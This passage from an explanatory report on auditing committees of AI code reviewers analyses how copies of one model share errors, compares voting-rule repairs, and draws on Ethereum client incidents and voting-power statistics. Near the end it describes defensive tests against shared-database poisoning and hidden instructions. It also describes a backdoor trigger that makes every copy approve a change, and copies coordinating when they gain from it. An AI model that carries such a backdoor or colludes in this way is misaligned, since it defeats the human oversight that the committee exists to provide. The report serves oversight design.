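If one administrator can edit all six AI reviewers' prompts alone, the cut is 1, however the auditor classifies the models. Suppose the company requires a second person to approve every prompt edit, which takes the administrator off the list. The table gives the results when the auditor counts only A's weights and the reviewers' private causes. In the second and third columns, each group counts as one player in the minimal coalitions and casts all its votes together.

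| | Seven separate reviewers | Four copies of A grouped | Four copies and F grouped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal decisive coalitions | 21 | 3 | 1 |
| Number that include the human | 15 | 1 | 0 |
| Cut for passing a change | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Cut for blocking a change | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Three-set condition | holds | holds | fails |

Before the four copies were grouped, the human was in most of the minimal coalitions. Now the human is one of three possible partners for the copies, alongside F and B. The copies can also block any change by themselves. The other three reviewers can block a change only if all three reject it.

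With F included, lineage A is the only minimal decisive coalition, which is the end state that Moon and Boudreaux define. Lineage A can decide without the human. The three-set condition fails because three sets, lineage A, B and the human, cover the whole committee. No two of them cover it, so requiring approval from two of the three groups would still be safe if everyone reads the votes from one log.

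The security database, which A1, A2, F and B all consult, doesn't change any of the cuts in the second and third columns, but it does change the result of the three-set test when F is separate. In that case, the four copies, the four database users and the human together cover all seven reviewers, so the condition fails even though the cut for passing a change is still 2. The auditor should report both results because a cut describes only the current rule, while the three-set condition describes what any rule could achieve.

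### Comparing the repairs

For payment changes, the auditor lists F with lineage A, so the current rule has a cut of 1. The next table shows what each repair would do, counting A's weights, the shared database and each reviewer's private cause. Where lineage A gets only one vote, a majority of its five members decides it.

| Voting rule or change | Cut for passing | Cut for blocking | Can AI reviewers pass a change without the human? |
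|---|---|---|---|
| Current rule, 5 of 7 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 6 of 7 | 2 | 1 | yes |
| 7 of 7 | 3 | 1 | no |
| Unrelated models replace A3 and A4 | 2 | 1 | yes |
| One vote per lineage, 2 of 3 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 5 of 7, including the human | 2 | 1 | no |
| Separate databases | 1 | 1 | yes |
| One vote per lineage and separate databases | 2 | 2 | yes |

Raising the threshold is the simplest repair, but it makes blocking easier. Under a six-vote rule, any two reviewers can stop a change, and under unanimity any one can. Suppose a group has g of the n votes and a change needs m approvals. The group can't pass a change alone if g is below m, and can't block one alone if the other n − g members can supply m approvals. Both hold only if:

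g < m ≤ n − g

A threshold can prevent a group from both passing and blocking proposals on its own only if the group has fewer than half the votes. With four copies on a committee of seven, m would have to be above 4 to prevent passing and at most 3 to prevent blocking, so no threshold prevents both, even if F is unrelated to the copies. The current threshold of five prevents both only for groups of one or two.

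A higher threshold can still reduce accidents without changing the cut. In He and Yu's simulation, three reviewers read the same faulty source, and the cut is 1 whether a change needs two approvals or three. When the reviewers were copies of one model, the committee passed 97 percent of unsafe changes with two approvals required and 74 percent with three, because one copy sometimes avoided the error.

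Replacing A3 and A4 with instances of two unrelated models reduces lineage A to three votes, which is too few to pass a change alone but still enough to block one. The database is then the larger problem because it reaches four reviewers, one short of the number needed to pass a change. If the two new models also consulted it, it would reach six, and the number of causes needed to pass a change would fall back to one. It would be better to replace A1 and A2 instead, with models that don't use the database. A's weights would then reach A3, A4 and F, the database would reach F and B, and passing a change would take three causes. To stop lineage A from blocking alone, the company would have to replace a third copy.

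The cap of one vote per lineage applies Malkhi and Reiter's idea of counting each group as a single voter. Lineage A, B and the human have one vote each, and two approvals pass a change. If the weights were the only common cause, both cuts would be 2. But the database reaches B as well as A1, A2 and F, which are a majority of lineage A, so a false entry could decide two of the three votes. The company could instead require all five members of lineage A to agree before the lineage counts as approving, which would raise the cut for passing to 2. A false entry could still block a change, because that would take only one rejection within the lineage and another from B.

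A cap also discards some useful disagreement. If A1 is the only copy told to look for security flaws and it finds one, the other members of its lineage can outvote it, and its rejection is left out of the final count. Under the current rule, that rejection would count as one of the three needed to block. The company could keep such warnings by sending any change that divides a lineage to further review. The company also has to know which copies share a lineage, because a developer could gain a second vote by not disclosing a base model.

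Requiring the human's approval leaves 15 minimal decisive coalitions, each consisting of the human and four AI reviewers. Neither A's weights nor the database can pass a change alone, because neither reaches the human. This protection depends on the human reading only the code, as the committee's human does. If the human also consulted the shared database, as A1, A2, F and B do, one false entry would reach five reviewers, including the one whose approval is compulsory, and the cut would return to 1. Reading a summary written by A could have the same effect. The human can also block any change, which may be acceptable for payments but slow for routine corrections.

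The repair that He and Yu emphasise is to give each reviewer a separate data source. Their simulation compared three copies of one model with three different models under a two-vote rule. When all three reviewers read the same faulty source, the copies passed 97.3 percent of unsafe changes and the different models passed 96.8 percent. When three copies read separate sources and only one was faulty, they passed 6.7 percent. Disagreement between reviewers also rose from 26 to 91 percent, so a split vote can be a useful warning that one source is wrong.

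These figures don't show that using different models is pointless, because He and Yu programmed how faults spread in the simulation and left out faults in the models themselves when they compared these committees. They have designed a 120-task test for real language models but have not reported results. On the seven-reviewer committee, five reviewers still depend on A's weights even if their databases are separate.

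Of the repairs in the table, only the cap combined with separate databases raises both cuts to 2, so that no single cause can pass or block a change. Lineages A and B together can still pass a change over the human's objection. The company could prevent this by also requiring the human's approval, but the cut for blocking would then fall to 1 because the human alone could block any change.

A repair that works as planned can fail when reviewers choose their own sources. If A3 searches the security database during a review, one more reviewer has read it than the auditor planned for. He and Yu therefore propose computing the cut once when choosing the reviewers and again after the vote, using logs of what each reviewer actually read. If the second figure is below the required minimum, the change doesn't go ahead, and the company has to revise the reviewers, the evidence or the rule and hold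 a new vote.

### Ethereum's limits on shared software

Ethereum, a public blockchain, faces the same problem on a much larger scale. Its validators are computers that vote on which blocks of transactions to accept, and their voting power depends on how much of Ethereum's currency their owners have deposited. A block becomes final, and practically irreversible, when validators with two thirds of the deposits support it. Validators can run any of several programs, called clients, that separate teams wrote to the same specification. Validators that run the same client share its bugs, much as copies of A share its weights.

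Ethereum's guide *Client diversity* warns that a bug in a client with more than one third of the network can stop blocks from becoming final, and that a bug in a client with two thirds could make an invalid chain final. In the committee's terms, a client's users become a blocking coalition at one third and a decisive one at two thirds.

eth2book.info's *Diversity* describes what would happen at each level. Below one third, the chain carries on as normal while the client's users lose some income. Above one third, nothing becomes final, and the protocol gradually reduces the deposits of validators that aren't taking part. If a client with about half the network accepted an invalid block, the chain would split in two. Within three to four weeks, each half could have reduced the other's deposits so far that it had two thirds of what remained, and the split would be permanent. With two thirds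 from the start, the invalid chain could become final in about 13 minutes, before anyone could intervene.

According to Prysm's *Mainnet postmortems*, a bug in December 2025 overloaded nearly all computers running the client Prysm. Participation across the network fell to as low as 75 percent, and 18.5 percent of blocks were missing for several hours. Blocks continued to become final because more than two thirds of the validators were still voting. In October, *Client diversity* had put Prysm's share at 31 percent, just under the lower limit.

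Using different clients doesn't protect against a weakness they share. In May 2023, a flood of votes that referred to old blocks overloaded both Prysm and another client, Teku. Although Prysm ran only about a third of the network, participation fell to 40 percent on the first day, and blocks stopped becoming final for about 25 minutes. On the second day, participation fell to 31 percent, and blocks stopped becoming final for almost an hour.

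A worse case occurred in February 2025 on Holesky, a network for testing Ethereum upgrades. Seri-Levi reports in *The Pectra Holesky Incident* that three separately developed clients, Geth, Nethermind and Besu, had the same wrong contract address in their settings. All three accepted an invalid block, and because together they ran more than two thirds of the network, most validators voted for it. An auditor who grouped the validators by client would have found three groups, even though the same wrong setting affected all of them. Similarly, if the company replaced copies of A with other models but gave every model the same faulty prompt, the models could still fail together.

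On the seven-reviewer committee, Ethereum's one-third limit would allow a lineage two seats, which matches the earlier finding that the five-vote rule is safe from groups of one or two. But Ethereum doesn't enforce the limit on clients. It relies on warnings and on penalties that grow when many validators fail together. After the December bug, Prysm warned that Lighthouse, the most popular client, might have more than 56 percent of the network. *Client diversity* had estimated 43 percent in October, although the two figures come from different sources. Validators who leave a faulty client can protect themselves but make the network more dependent on another one.

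## Calculate the risk when copies are only partly correlated

The recount of decisive coalitions treats the four copies of A either as four separate voters or as one. Most real copies fall in between, because they agree more often than independent reviewers would, but not always. The count also ignores frequency. The structural cut is 1 if a single cause can mislead enough reviewers to pass a change, whether that happens every week or once in ten years. To estimate how often a bad change will pass, the auditor must assign probabilities to the votes. Four tools can help, and each needs more data than the one before. They come from voting theory, statistics and reliability engineering, and it is an inference that they also apply to auditing copies of a model.

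### Voting power with a shared standard

The simplest tool requires no data about the reviewers' past votes. It comes from Straffin (1977), *Homogeneity, independence, and power indices*, which linked the two standard power indices to two assumptions about how voters behave. Both of his theorems concern the probability that one voter's choice decides the result. Petróczy and Csató (2026) restate them in *Voting power in the Council of the European Union*.

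Under the independence assumption, each voter's chance of approving a proposal is a separate random number between 0 and 1. Each voter approves half of all proposals on average, and a voter's chance of deciding the result equals the Banzhaf index. Under the homogeneity assumption, all voters have the same chance t of approving a given proposal, with t drawn at random for each proposal. A proposal that everyone finds attractive has a t close to 1. A voter's chance of deciding the result then equals the Shapley–Shubik index.

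On the seven-reviewer committee, an independent reviewer has the 15/64 chance calculated earlier, or 23.4 percent. With a common t, the chance that exactly four of the other six approve is:

∫₀¹ 15t⁴(1 − t)² dt = 1/7, or 14.3 percent

Straffin also allowed a mixed case, which *Local Monotonicity of Voting Power* (Braham and Steffen, 2002) sets out formally. The voters form groups, and each group has its own t, independent of the other groups' values. This suits a committee with several copies of one model. The table gives each reviewer's chance of deciding the result, depending on which reviewers share a standard.

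| | Nobody | Four copies of A | Four copies and F | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of A | 23.4% | 21.9% | 20.0% | 14.3% |
| Fine-tuned version F | 23.4% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 14.3% |
| Model B or the human | 23.4% | 20.0% | 16.7% | 14.3% |
| Chance that a change passes | 22.7% | 30.0% | 33.3% | 37.5% |

If all of lineage A shares a standard, the human has less influence than a copy of A, although each has one vote. The copies are fairly loosely linked here, because two reviewers with the same t still vote separately. They agree on two thirds of changes on average, a correlation of 1/3.

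Braham and Steffen show that a voter who shares a standard with others can decide the result more often than an independent voter with more votes. In one of their examples, a voter with 30 votes behaves independently and decides the result 40 percent of the time, while a voter with 26 votes shares a standard with two others and decides it 47 percent of the time.

Critics dispute whether such numbers measure the power that a voting rule gives its members. Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, object that the homogeneity assumption treats voters as if they were clones. They think a measure of the rule itself should leave out any information about how voters resemble each other. In the earlier *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power* (2000), they distinguish two kinds of power. One is influence over whether a proposal passes, which they think the Banzhaf index measures.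 The other is a voter's expected share of a prize that the winners divide, which is closer to what the Shapley–Shubik index was designed for. Reviewers of software changes have no prize to divide, so an auditor needs to measure the first kind.

Braham and Steffen reply that every index assumes something about behaviour, including the Banzhaf index, which assumes that voters are unconnected. They give the example of a bank where some departments work to expand credit and others to limit risk. Anyone who knows this structure can expect members of each department to vote alike before any vote takes place. Das and Rezek (2018), in *Voting Power*, likewise say the standard indices share a fundamental flaw because each depends on one particular probability model.

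Braham and Steffen have the better argument for an audit of copies, because the auditor knows from the configuration files which reviewers run on A's weights, and the audit is about clones. Straffin's version also avoids an objection that Haimanko (2025) raises in *On subgame consistency of the Shapley-Shubik power index* against the usual account of the Shapley–Shubik index, in which voters join the winning side one at a time. Reviewers who vote simultaneously don't join in any order, and Straffin's model doesn't need one.

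But the assumption that t is equally likely to take any value is a convention. Real reviewers should approve most good changes and few bad ones. The auditor can therefore use the table to compare the reviewers' influence, but can't use its bottom row to predict how many bad changes will pass.

### The effective number of votes

With records of past mistakes, the auditor can measure how much the reviewers' errors overlap. If n reviewers have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, the effective number of votes is:

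n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from survey sampling, where people from the same household or village tend to give similar answers. The average of n independent votes, each with variance σ², has variance σ²/n. If each pair of votes has correlation ρ, this variance is multiplied by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. The formula gives the number of independent votes whose average would be equally precise. That number is n when ρ is 0 and 1 when ρ is 1. As n grows, it approaches 1/ρ, so reviewers with a correlation of 0.5 can never provide more than two effective votes.

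In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. One hundred people had labelled every pair, and Kohli took their most common answer as correct. The models were wrong on 28 to 36 percent of the pairs.

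The nine models' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.391, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0 percent of the pairs, barely more than the 71.8 percent of its best member. In a simulation where the models kept their individual error patterns but voted independently, the panel reached about 94 percent.

All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The nine gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and 29 of those answers were wrong. Unanimous answers were therefore wrong about 9 percent of the time, compared with about 0.02 percent for independent judges.

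Some of this overlap could arise because certain pairs are hard for everyone. Kohli tested this by shuffling each model's errors among pairs on which people had disagreed to a similar degree. The average correlation fell to 0.06, so difficulty measured this way explains only a small part of the overlap. The correct answer was sometimes doubtful, and 36 of the 51 pairs came from the third on which people disagreed most. But on the pairs where at least 80 percent of people agreed, the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes.

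New prompts and a higher randomness setting hardly changed the result. It fell to 1.94 when the models reasoned step by step. Choosing one model per family also lowered it, to 1.93, because the best models tended to fail on the same pairs. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that more accurate models share more errors.

None of the nine judges was a copy of another, so an auditor can't apply 0.391 to four copies of A, which could easily be more correlated. At a correlation of 0.9, the four copies would provide 1.08 effective votes. Kohli also warns that the correlation may differ for code review, so the auditor should measure it on the committee's own work.

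### What an average correlation can hide

The effective number of votes summarises correlations between pairs of reviewers, but a bad change needs five approvals to pass. He and Yu point out in *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) that two groups can have the same error rates and pairwise correlations, yet differ greatly in how often many members fail together. The table shows an invented example with two possible versions of lineage A and 1,000 bad changes.

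| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that none of the five approves | 580 | 700 |
| Changes that exactly one approves | 400 | 100 |
| Changes that exactly two approve | 0 | 200 |
| Changes that all five approve | 20 | 0 |
| Error rate of each reviewer | 10% | 10% |
| Correlation between any two | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Effective votes | 3.5 | 3.5 |

In both versions, the errors are spread evenly over the reviewers in lineage A, so any two of them wrongly approve 20 of the same changes. In version 1, every pair shares the same 20, and lineage A passes all of them without another reviewer's approval. In version 2, each pair shares a different 20, so at most two members of the lineage wrongly approve any one change. Even if model B and the human also approve it, a bad change gets at most four approvals, which is too few to pass.

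An auditor who reports only the correlation or the effective number of votes would rate the two versions as equally safe. The auditor could see the difference by counting, from the same records, the bad changes that got three, four or five wrong approvals.

### A common-cause model

Engineers who design backup equipment can represent version 1 with a common-cause model. Two pumps may break down separately, or one flood may disable both, so the model divides each pump's failure rate into a private part and a shared part. Engineers often call the shared fraction the beta factor, β.

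Software engineers met the same problem with N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program in the hope that their mistakes won't coincide. He and Yu recount that a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson challenged this assumption of independence by showing that separately produced versions can fail together. Independence is even harder to assume for copies of A, because they don't have separate authors.

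Suppose each of the seven reviewers wrongly approves 10 percent of bad changes. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least five approve the same one is:

21 × 0.1⁵ × 0.9² + 7 × 0.1⁶ × 0.9 + 0.1⁷ ≈ 0.00018

That is about 0.018 percent, or one bad change in 5,700.

Now suppose that half of the error rate in lineage A comes from one shared cause, such as a type of flaw that A's training never covered. The cause is present in 5 percent of bad changes, and all five members of the lineage then approve. In the other 95 percent, each member errs independently at a rate r that keeps its total at 10 percent:

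0.05 + 0.95r = 0.10, so r ≈ 0.053

Whenever the cause is present, the change gets the five votes it needs to pass. Other combinations of errors add only about 0.002 percentage points to the chance that a bad change passes. That chance is therefore about 5 percent, roughly 280 times what it would be with independent errors. Each reviewer still judges 90 percent of bad changes correctly, so testing the reviewers one at a time would not reveal the increase.

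He and Yu prove that if one cause makes a group of copies approve a bad change, and the group has enough votes to pass it, the risk is at least the probability of that cause. Adding copies can't lower this minimum while the group can still pass a change alone. Even if only 1 percent of lineage A's error rate came from the shared cause, a bad change would pass 0.12 percent of the time, more than six times the independent figure.

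The model also assigns probabilities to the repairs that the auditor compared by counting causes. The next table assumes that A's weights are the only shared cause and all reviewers, including any replacements, err 10 percent of the time.

| Voting rule or change | Independent errors | Half of lineage A's error rate shared |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 7 | 0.018% | 5.0% |
| 6 of 7 | 0.0006% | 0.95% |
| 5 of 7, including the human | 0.013% | 0.50% |
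| Unrelated models replace A3 and A4 | 0.018% | 0.27% |
| 7 of 7 | 0.00001% | 0.05% |

If errors are independent, requiring a sixth vote lowers the risk far more than requiring the human's vote, and replacing two copies does not lower it at all. With the shared cause, requiring the human's vote lowers the risk more than requiring a sixth vote, and replacing two copies lowers it more than either. When A's weights are the only shared cause, requiring a sixth vote and requiring the human's vote both give a cut of 2, while replacing two copies and requiring unanimity both give a cut of 3, so the count alone cannot be used to rank the repairs within each pair.

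If the shared cause affects the four copies but not the fine-tuned version, F, the copies need one more approval from F, B or the human, and the risk falls from 5 percent to about 1.4 percent.

In practice, a shared cause may not mislead every copy. If it has a 90 percent chance of misleading each member of lineage A, and still accounts for half of their error rate, the risk is about 3.6 percent. Assuming that all five always fail together therefore overstates the risk somewhat, but the risk is still far above 0.018 percent.

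To estimate the shared cause, the auditor can start from a measured correlation. If p is each reviewer's error rate and one cause produces all of the correlation ρ, the probability of that cause is:

c = ρp / (1 − p + ρp)

With an error rate of 10 percent and a correlation of 0.36, the average that Gorbett and colleagues measured within model families, c is 3.8 percent. This estimate assumes a single cause, but the auditor can also calculate a ceiling without that assumption. All five members can't be wrong together more often than any two of them are, so the ceiling is 4.2 percent of bad changes, the rate at which two reviewers with these figures are both wrong. A low ceiling is reassuring, but a high one doesn't establish that the risk is high. For version 2 of lineage A, the ceiling would be 2 percent although the true figure is zero.

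### A bound on matching wrong approvals

He and Yu's fault model doesn't require the auditor to know the causes. It asks how many reviewers might wrongly approve the same bad change in a plausible worst case, and sets the voting threshold above that number. It has five quantities:

- N is the number of reviewers, and q is the number of approvals needed.
- f is the largest number of reviewers that an attacker might control. The model allows them to do anything.
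- e is a limit on how many of the remaining reviewers wrongly approve the same bad change. The probability of exceeding it is at most δ, which the auditor chooses.
- u is a similar limit for good changes. It covers reviewers whose approval is missing because they reject the change, abstain or answer too late, and the probability of exceeding it is at most ε.

The threshold then has to meet three conditions:

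q > f + e

2q − N > f

q ≤ N − f − u

The first condition prevents a bad change from passing, since such a change can collect at most f approvals from controlled reviewers and e from mistaken ones. The second prevents two contradictory decisions. Any two sets of q reviewers share at least 2q − N members, so at least one shared member is outside the attacker's control and won't sign both. This condition matters less for a committee that reads all votes from a single log. The third ensures that good changes can pass even when the controlled reviewers refuse to vote.

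The choice of δ has a large effect when copies share a cause. The table uses the common-cause figures for the committee and assumes that an attacker controls none of the reviewers.

| Permitted chance of exceeding e | e with independent errors | e with the shared cause | Approvals needed with the shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 1% | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.1% | 4 | 6 | 7 |

The last column covers only the first condition. At 10 percent, the two committees look equally safe because the shared cause is rarer than the permitted risk. At 1 percent, e rises to 5, and the current five-vote rule is no longer enough. Before looking at the results, an auditor should therefore set δ based on the harm a bad change could do.

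He and Yu illustrate the conditions with two invented committees of seven reviewers, one of whom an attacker controls. For seven clones, they assume that e is 5 and u is 2. Safety then requires all seven approvals, but good changes are guaranteed only four, so no threshold works. For reviewers from three model families, they assume that e is 2 and u is 1, and a threshold of exactly five meets all the conditions. These examples show how the calculation works, but they are not evidence that mixed committees achieve such low values.

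A simpler method treats every reviewer that might err as if an attacker controlled it, and requires N ≥ 3(f + e) + 1. The mixed committee would then need ten reviewers instead of seven. He and Yu consider this too pessimistic for ordinary use, because a mistaken reviewer doesn't sign two contradictory decisions. They suggest the method as a fallback when the measurements are out of date.

To estimate e, the auditor gives the whole committee a set of bad changes with known flaws and counts the wrong approvals for each one. The estimate is the smallest number for which the auditor can be confident that the chance of more wrong approvals is below δ. The auditor estimates u in the same way, using good changes. He and Yu recommend using the upper end of the confidence interval, and repeating the estimate at least every 30 days and after any change to a model, data source or tool.

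Small values of δ need large samples, as with the trials needed to rebut a presumption. Even if no change in the sample exceeds the proposed limit, it takes 299 known bad changes to support a δ of 1 percent with 95 percent confidence, and about three million to support a δ of one in a million. Few companies have that many known bad changes, so for severe harms the auditor may have to report that the data can't support the limit.

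The votes can't replace these tests. He and Yu prove that a rule that only counts votes can't guarantee that a change is good, because the same seven votes could occur for a good change or a bad one. The auditor needs outside evidence, such as a program that checks the change or a tested limit on wrong approvals.

### Rare and deliberate failures

All these estimates describe the changes in the test set, and correlation can vary with the subject. *On Penrose's square-root law and beyond*, which generalises Straffin's model, gives the example of a strongly Catholic country, where voters may have closely related views on abortion but not on speed limits. Copies of A could likewise make unrelated mistakes about documentation but the same mistakes about encryption. Using the average correlation across both would understate the risk for encryption, so the auditor should estimate the correlation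 separately for each type of change.

In the common-cause model, lineage A passes 5 percent of bad changes because the shared cause is present in 5 percent of them. An attacker who submits only changes with that cause will get all of them through, so the average does not predict the risk from an attacker. He and Yu accept that a limit estimated from routine work may fail when an adversary chooses the tasks. They recommend adding tests with false entries in a shared data source, ambiguous policies, hidden instructions to the reviewers, and traps aimed at one model family.

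Such tests cover only the attacks that someone thought of. Suppose A's weights contain a backdoor that makes every copy approve any change with a certain trigger, and the trigger appears by chance in one change in 100,000. A test with 3,000 changes has about a 3 percent chance of including it. On changes without the trigger, the copies may disagree as often as unrelated models do, and the measured correlation will then be low. Copies that coordinate only when they have something to gain could produce the same pattern.

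For deliberate action, He and Yu propose either using a limit that holds for every change an attacker could choose or moving the reviewers an attacker could influence from e to f. The second is easier for an auditor, who can use access records to identify the reviewers someone could steer. If one party can replace the weights of the four copies, f is 4, and the first and third conditions can't both hold, however low the correlation was in tests. This matches the earlier result that no threshold protects the committee from a group with four of the seven votes.
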